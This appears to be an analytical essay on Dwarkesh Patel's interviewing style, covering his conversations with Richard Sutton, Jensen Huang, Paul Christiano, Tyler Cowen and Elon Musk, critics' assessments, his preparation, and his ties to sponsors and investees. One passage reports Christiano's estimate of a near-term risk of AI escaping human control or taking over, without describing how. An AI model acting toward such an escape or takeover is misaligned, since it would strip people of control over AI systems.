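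After several minutes, Patel asked a question that didn't depend on these definitions. If AI must learn from experience, as Sutton argued, why couldn't developers start with an LLM and add experience to it? Sutton admitted that this didn't have to fail in principle. In practice, he said, researchers who start from human knowledge get attached to it, and methods that rely on experience overtake theirs.

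They then argued about how children learn. Patel thought they imitate adults, but Sutton said that psychologists find no imitation in basic animal learning. Patel cited Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist he had interviewed before. Henrich argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". When Sutton said they weren't arguing, just sharing different ways of thinking, Patel replied, "I think argument is useful."

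Patel and Sutton had trouble because they had different examples of intelligence in mind. Patel wanted to explain how humans got to the moon, while Sutton thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, thought the conversation would have gone better if they had cleared this up early. Andrej Karpathy also said they were "slightly speaking past each other", in a comment reposted on MarketNews. He thought this was because Sutton had a very different design in mind, a machine that learns like a child and never goes through a stage of imitating web pages.

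Patel noticed the problem late. Nearly 38 minutes in, he said that he might be using the word "generalization" differently from Sutton, and explained what he meant by it. In his later reflection, he gave a fairer account of Sutton's argument that LLMs can't learn on the job and that making them bigger won't change that. Sutton's view, as Patel described it, was that a new design that could learn continually would need no separate training phase, and so would make LLMs obsolete. Patel still disagreed. According to a summary of the reflection, he compared training on human text to fossil fuels, which civilization needed on the way to renewable energy.

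### Leaving terms unexplained

Patel avoids stopping a guest to define terms for listeners. His opening question to Huang used "GDS2", "HBM" and "ODM" without explaining them. He gave his reasons in the 2024 progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, after his technical conversation with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had become a surprise hit. He felt he ought to ask guests to explain things for the audience first, but he found those pauses "annoying and patronizing". He had come to believe that people want to hear the conversation he would have with his friends at dinner, and that they learn well by immersion.

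A reader disagreed strongly in the comments, saying they hadn't felt patronized when he asked for explanations. They liked these questions because they often had no time to pause an episode and look things up, and because they found it useful to hear how experts describe the basics.

One popular episode is weak evidence for the policy, and Patel himself says it did well partly because the three of them are good friends. The links in his transcripts help readers, but not someone listening on a walk. The Sutton interview suggests that the policy also has a drawback for Patel. "Goal" and "prediction" are everyday words that no listener would have asked him to define, but he too would have benefited from asking Sutton to define them.

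### Letting Paul Christiano speak

In November 2026 Patel opened his second interview with Paul Christiano with a very broad question, "what is your assessment of our situation today?" Christiano answered at length that AI might escape human control very soon. Patel asked whether he meant a risk of AIs taking over within the next 6 to 12 months, and then how large the risk was. Christiano said it was closer to 10% than 1% over the next year. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that "more than usual" the guest was there to explain his view and deliver an urgent message. He didn't mean this as criticism, and he recommended the whole interview.

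Patel probably chose to press Christiano less than Huang, and the choice was reasonable. Huang avoided questions, so Patel had to repeat them, while Christiano gave a probability as soon as Patel asked for one. Christiano's claim was also alarming enough that listeners needed to hear the whole scenario before they could judge any objection to it. But Patel had reasons to press him. Christiano had just joined the board of OpenAI, although he was speaking as a private citizen. And three days before, Patel had published his own essay predicting early superintelligence, so he was less likely to ask where the one in three came from, which a sceptic would ask first.

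### Questions nobody can answer on the spot

In *The mission*, a strategy note from December 2025, Patel writes that he keeps asking himself what he learned from an interview. If he learned little after a week of research and hours of conversation, he sees no hope for the audience. But no one could answer some of the questions that interest him most on the spot, because they draw on several fields and take hours or days of thought and calculation. He used to be annoyed with historians who wouldn't speculate about how events might have turned out differently, and with social scientists who wouldn't say what their work implied for a world full of AIs. He now thinks it ridiculous to expect bold ideas about advanced AI from a scholar who is considering the subject for the first time.

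The problem with AI researchers is different. They have thought about his questions, but the best of them work for companies that don't let them talk freely. He therefore planned to give essays the same standing as interviews. He could read the scholars' books and work out the implications himself, and he expected the writing to improve the interviews too. He compares a guest to Roger Federer, whose skill you only see when he's playing someone decent, not when he's hitting a ball against a wall. As a compromise, a reader suggested that Patel and a guest argue by email and condense the result into an essay. Patel's edited interview with Gwern Branwen had already come close to that.

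In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was puzzled by people who expected human-level AI soon and were also excited about current reinforcement learning. Labs were paying for practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this work would be pointless if the labs were close to an AI that could learn as people do. By November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks models are less useful in most work because they can't learn on the job. But he thinks AI research, like mathematics, produces results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. AIs good at this one job could fit all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year.

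He changed his mind during months of arguing about recursive self-improvement, with a series of podcast guests and with his general manager, Max Farrens, while the two of them wrote the essay. Conversation may therefore have taught him more than you would expect from the strategy note, but no single answer from a guest changed his mind, and he was also writing and running experiments during those months.

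When Patel and Farrens recorded their replies to critics, Farrens asked the questions. A reader had objected that much of the work of building AI lies in turning vague aims into data and tests that a model can't cheat. Patel said there were two parts to this and talked mostly about the tests. Farrens summed up his answer, then said that where the data would come from was "the part I don't think I understand". Patel replied that in his study with Jerry Han, training data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating it artificially, neither of which requires expertise outside machine learning.

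## How commentators and critics judge the interviews

### Tyler Cowen's praise

Tyler Cowen has recommended Patel's interviews since the podcast was called The Lunar Society. In *My podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*, Cowen quoted from one of their early conversations and gave a one-word verdict, "Recommended." After their third interview, Cowen (2024) called Patel "one of the very best interviewers around" in *My new podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*. Mercury also quotes Cowen as calling him "highly rated but still underrated", but gives no source. Cowen doesn't explain in any of these remarks what Patel does well.

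Cowen should be a good judge, because he hosts Conversations with Tyler, which Patel has called the best interview podcast. But he also has an interest in Patel's success. He was the second guest on Patel's podcast, and he later gave Patel a grant through Emergent Ventures. In their fourth episode together, in January 2025, he volunteered to speak for a sponsor, the trading firm Jane Street. Patel noted that no guest had taken part in a sponsor's message before. These ties don't seem to have softened the interview, in which Patel pressed Cowen hard on economic growth.

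Cowen is less keen on podcasts in general. When Patel asked him in the early interview what they were for, he first suggested, "To anaesthetize people?" He added that they let people exercise without feeling like idiots, and that listeners occasionally learn something.

### Knowing when to follow up

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh's 3rd Podcast With Tyler Cowen* (2024) that Patel chose excellent questions throughout and had an "excellent sense of when to follow up and how, and when to pivot". A reader who agreed attributed this to Patel's preparation, which includes reading his guests' books and thinking about how they see the world.

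Part of that interview supports them both. Patel asked what would change as AI models went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 and GPT-7. Cowen doubted that developers could keep making the models more intelligent. Patel asked only, "Why not?" Cowen said that some problems may have no answer because the universe isn't that legible, and called this a Hayekian point. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a society depends on is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can gather it.

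Patel then used Hayek to argue the opposite. He said that billions of communicating copies of an AI would hold an enormous amount of scattered knowledge, and together might be much more powerful than people expected. Cowen agreed that such networks would be "super productive", but thought human behaviour and regulation would still hold them back. He also said that nobody yet understood what tacit, or unwritten, knowledge means for an AI. Anyone could have asked Patel's first follow-up question, but the second required some knowledge of Hayek. Patel had probably been reading about Hayek for another part of the interview, since Cowen had just written a book about the great economists.

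Gwern Branwen also thought, before he agreed to his own interview, that Patel was doing "the best work around", better than more famous interviewers of AI researchers. He agreed because he wanted to help Patel and to put his own part in the history of AI on record. He adds that Patel prepared thoroughly. Branwen already liked Patel, and he has since had reason to be grateful, because an appeal at the end of the episode brought him a six-figure sum in donations over the next few years. He also reports that when clips of the re-enacted interview reappeared on Twitter in mid-2026, most of the comments were extremely negative.

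### Profiles in the press

Journalists have mostly praised Patel for depth. Tharin Pillay wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), an entry in TIME's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, that the show had become vital listening for people who work on the technology, and that Patel talked to people twice his age with "the confidence of a colleague and the casualness of a dinner guest". The technology journalist Ashlee Vance interviewed him the following spring, and the notes to that interview, *Dwarkesh Patel Wants People to Learn Things* (Vance and Patel, 2025), praise him for refusing to dumb things down for any audience.

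The Economist wrote in 2025 that Patel "rose from nowhere to become Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster", a line quoted in his Wikipedia entry, *Dwarkesh Patel*. "From nowhere" is only partly true. He had no audience or credentials in 2020, but Bryan Caplan introduced him to economists at George Mason University besides Cowen. Anil Varanasi, who paid for Patel's first six months, was a former student of Caplan's. Caplan also took Patel to gatherings at the Austin home of Steve Kuhn, a billionaire and former hedge fund manager. These details come from Benjamin Wallace's New York Times profile of April 2026, which Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh!* (2026) quotes at length. Kuhn told the paper that even then Patel "in some ways commanded the room", and he offered to invest in the podcast in return for a share of it.

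Caplan, Kuhn and Varanasi all knew Patel early and wanted him to do well, so their memories of his promise deserve somewhat less weight. Caplan's remark about close-reading questions is better evidence than Kuhn's remark about the room, because anyone can check Caplan's against the 2020 interview.

### How other hosts prepare

Patel thinks his preparation sets him apart. When Mercury asked him in 2024 about competitors, including Lex Fridman, who hosts one of the world's most popular interview podcasts, he said that sometimes "it doesn't feel like they're trying". He described popular podcasters, without naming any, who walk into a studio after one day of preparation. He said that just by spending a week on an episode, he had found an obvious gap in what looked like a crowded field.

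At least one other host prepares even more. In *Behind the Scenes of My Interview Research Process*, Joseph Walker explains how he prepared to interview Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about probability and risk. He attended Taleb's two-week course for five hours a night, a total of 50 hours. He also spent about 40 hours over roughly eight Saturdays with a tutor, solving problems from two textbooks on probability and statistics. His aunt, a maths teacher, helped him relearn the basics. He then spent nine days, or roughly another 100 hours, on what he calls intensive preparation, which consisted of reading, taking notes and making flashcards.

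If Patel works fifty hours a week, his usual week or two of preparation comes to between 50 and 100 hours. Walker spent around 190 hours preparing for Taleb, although he called that interview a special case. Patel couldn't do the same for every guest at his 2026 pace of one episode every twelve days, because it would take almost sixteen hours of study a day. So Patel's preparation is unusual for someone who publishes so often, but it isn't the most thorough.

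The two men's methods are very similar. Walker also asks experts which chapters matter, uses LLMs to look things up, and makes flashcards. Andy Matuschak, whose work led Patel to take up flashcards, questioned Walker about his methods. Walker's old notes for Taleb included a question about what Taleb thought of the economist Eugene Fama's arguments about financial bubbles. Walker said he wouldn't ask that now, partly because a good question should first explain the arguments.

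Ben Thompson has written about the same companies for years in his technology newsletter, Stratechery, which gives him an advantage that two weeks of reading can't provide. He interviewed Mark Zuckerberg in 2025, shortly after Patel did, and learned just beforehand that Patel's conversation had concentrated on AI models and competitors. In the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, he refers readers to Patel's interview for more detail on Llama, Meta's family of models. The referral supports the idea that Patel is the host to go to for technical matters, though it isn't a review of his interview.

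Thompson's own interview was about Meta's history. He began by listing products Meta had announced at past developer conferences, noted that most had been shut down or scaled back, and asked Zuckerberg whether that was a disappointment or a lesson. Later he recalled advising Facebook in 2015 to go beyond posts from friends, when the company still insisted that its purpose was to connect people. But he was also friendly. He said Zuckerberg was "preaching to the choir" about automated advertising, and that he himself had defended Meta's earlier decision not to sell access to its models.

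### Too friendly or too combative

TIME also mentions the criticism that podcasts like Patel's are too friendly to technology leaders and let them give meandering answers. It links to a March 2024 Bloomberg article that was mainly about Fridman. Pillay defends Patel by saying his goal is "to produce the highest quality intellectual content out there", but that doesn't explain how Patel deals with an evasive executive.

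In *The Idiot* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), Maddy Crowell argues that Fridman hardly ever challenges a false statement. When Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told him that the CIA was the biggest funder of journalism in the world, Fridman nodded along. Siobhan McHugh, who studies podcasts at the University of Wollongong, called his show "glorified PR". She argued that he gets access to world figures by letting guests present themselves as they wish, and that these figures then bring him more listeners. Crowell worries that leaders who can reach a huge audience this way have little reason to face a reporter. Bhaskar Sunkara, the president of The Nation and a former guest of Fridman's, disagreed. He thought that letting people talk at length reveals as much about their worldview as a hostile interview does.

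Crowell doesn't discuss Patel. McHugh's point about access could apply to Patel, who also interviews the heads of large companies, but he needs them less because his most popular guest is a naval historian. The complaint about unchallenged claims doesn't fit Patel's interview with Jensen Huang, in which the two argued over chip exports.

Patel's February 2026 interview with Elon Musk is a harder test. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls Musk an "unreliable narrator" who often says things that are plainly false. Patel objected several times. When Musk argued for data centres in space, Patel pointed out that Earth has plenty of room for solar panels. When Musk said that the mission of his AI company, xAI, was to understand the universe, and also talked about spreading intelligence and humanity, Patel told him that these seemed like three different goals.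 Musk replied that understanding the universe covered all of them, because it requires intelligence and probably consciousness. Mowshowitz found this reasoning very poor, since by Musk's own account AIs will be far more intelligent than people and could understand the universe without them.

Patel's quick objections aren't always accurate. When Musk defended physicists who had worked under the Nazis, saying they were stuck in a system, Patel called Werner Heisenberg "an enthusiastic Nazi". Heisenberg worked on Germany's nuclear programme but never joined the Nazi Party.

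An interviewer can also be friendly in his choice of topics. Mowshowitz notes that recent developments at Twitter, which Musk owns, didn't come up. The conversation lasted nearly three hours, so there was time for them. Patel picks topics by what he hopes to learn, so he may skip matters that a reporter would feel obliged to raise.

After the Huang interview, some listeners had the opposite complaint. Chew Your Grouse's *Adults and children* (2026) calls Patel impressively smart but says the best part was hearing Huang "beat Dwarkesh down" when Patel made simplistic arguments. The criticism is fair for some of Patel's analogies, but less so for his argument about AI hackers.

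A more careful critic, in the blog post *Dwarkesh, Lex, & Ezra*, asks whether nearly 40 minutes on one disagreement with Huang made the best possible podcast. The writer can't bear Fridman's show and is grateful to Patel for competing with it, but thinks an interview should resemble the conversation a listener would have had with the same access and time to prepare. By that standard, the writer considers Ezra Klein of the New York Times the best host. Klein defines terms even when he and the guest both know them, rarely makes the same objection twice, and moves on if a guest can't answer, letting listeners notice. The writer felt that Patel spent time pressing Huang for a concession when Huang could have been talking about things that only he knows.

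Mowshowitz admits that the argument was repetitive at times, but he thinks this was unavoidable and often revealing. He discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, so he had no financial reason to side with Patel against the company's chief executive. He also notes that nobody was talking about the first hour, when Patel asked ordinary business questions and got ordinary answers. Listeners may have talked about the second part because the two men argued in it.

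Klein's rule seems better suited to a scholar than to an executive lobbying to change the law. If a historian can't answer an objection, the host loses little by moving on to something the historian knows well. But listeners had good reason to want to know what Huang would admit about the risks of selling chips to China, and he made his largest concession late in the argument, after Klein would probably have changed the subject.

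The blogger and Patel also disagree about who the interviews are for. Patel told Mercury that a podcast is for him to learn from the guest, "and only incidentally for the audience".

### Friends, investments and sponsors

Patel is open about how close he is to the people he covers. He introduced the guests of his September 2026 debate on recursive self-improvement as some of the most insightful AI researchers he knew. In 2024 he told Mercury that he had met the people who were supposed to be in charge and found that he had thought about some subjects more than they had. He said he then realized he was "part of the clique" that has to do the thinking.

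Patel can discuss some questions more freely than his friends at the AI labs can. He once wrote that the people who could write a better essay on AI than his were bound by confidentiality or had better uses for their time. But he may also take on his friends' assumptions. Much of his case against Huang came from Anthropic, though he had also challenged Dario Amodei on the same policy, which is some evidence of independence. Listeners still can't tell which questions he would have asked if he had different friends.

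He also invests in guests' companies. Besides his stake in Reiner Pope's MatX, he has disclosed one in NewLimit, the longevity company that Jacob Kimmel co-founded. Listeners who read the disclosures can take his investments into account, but Patel still gains if an episode makes the company look good. The risk of bias is smaller when the guest teaches a subject, as Pope did in his lecture on how chips work, than when a founder talks about the company's prospects.

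Patel has several ties to Stripe. Its imprint, Stripe Press, published his book *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI, in July 2025. Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison has been a guest on the podcast, and the other co-founder, John Collison, joined Patel to interview Musk.

Many of Patel's sponsors sell to technology companies. Even in *Robert Caro* (2026), an interview with the biographer, Patel thanks Jane Street and two firms that sell tools for companies using AI agents. None of them has an obvious stake in what Caro says. But Patel recommends his sponsors personally, which makes it harder to separate their messages from his opinions. In an advertisement for the software-testing company Antithesis, he passed on praise from a technology leader at Jane Street, another sponsor. Mercury, which published the admiring profile in 2024, sponsored the Musk interview two years later. Patel already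 used Mercury for his business banking, according to the notes to *Elon Musk* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026).

The most awkward sponsor is xAI. Patel questioned Musk about its business and safety plans in February 2026, and by September he was advertising its Grok Bot. Patel wrote that his team uses the bot as a producer, for example to match his notes on a rough cut to the moments they refer to. The advertisement ran seven months after the interview, so it probably didn't affect how he treated Musk, but the sponsorship gives him a financial reason to be careful the next time he interviews Musk or reports on xAI.
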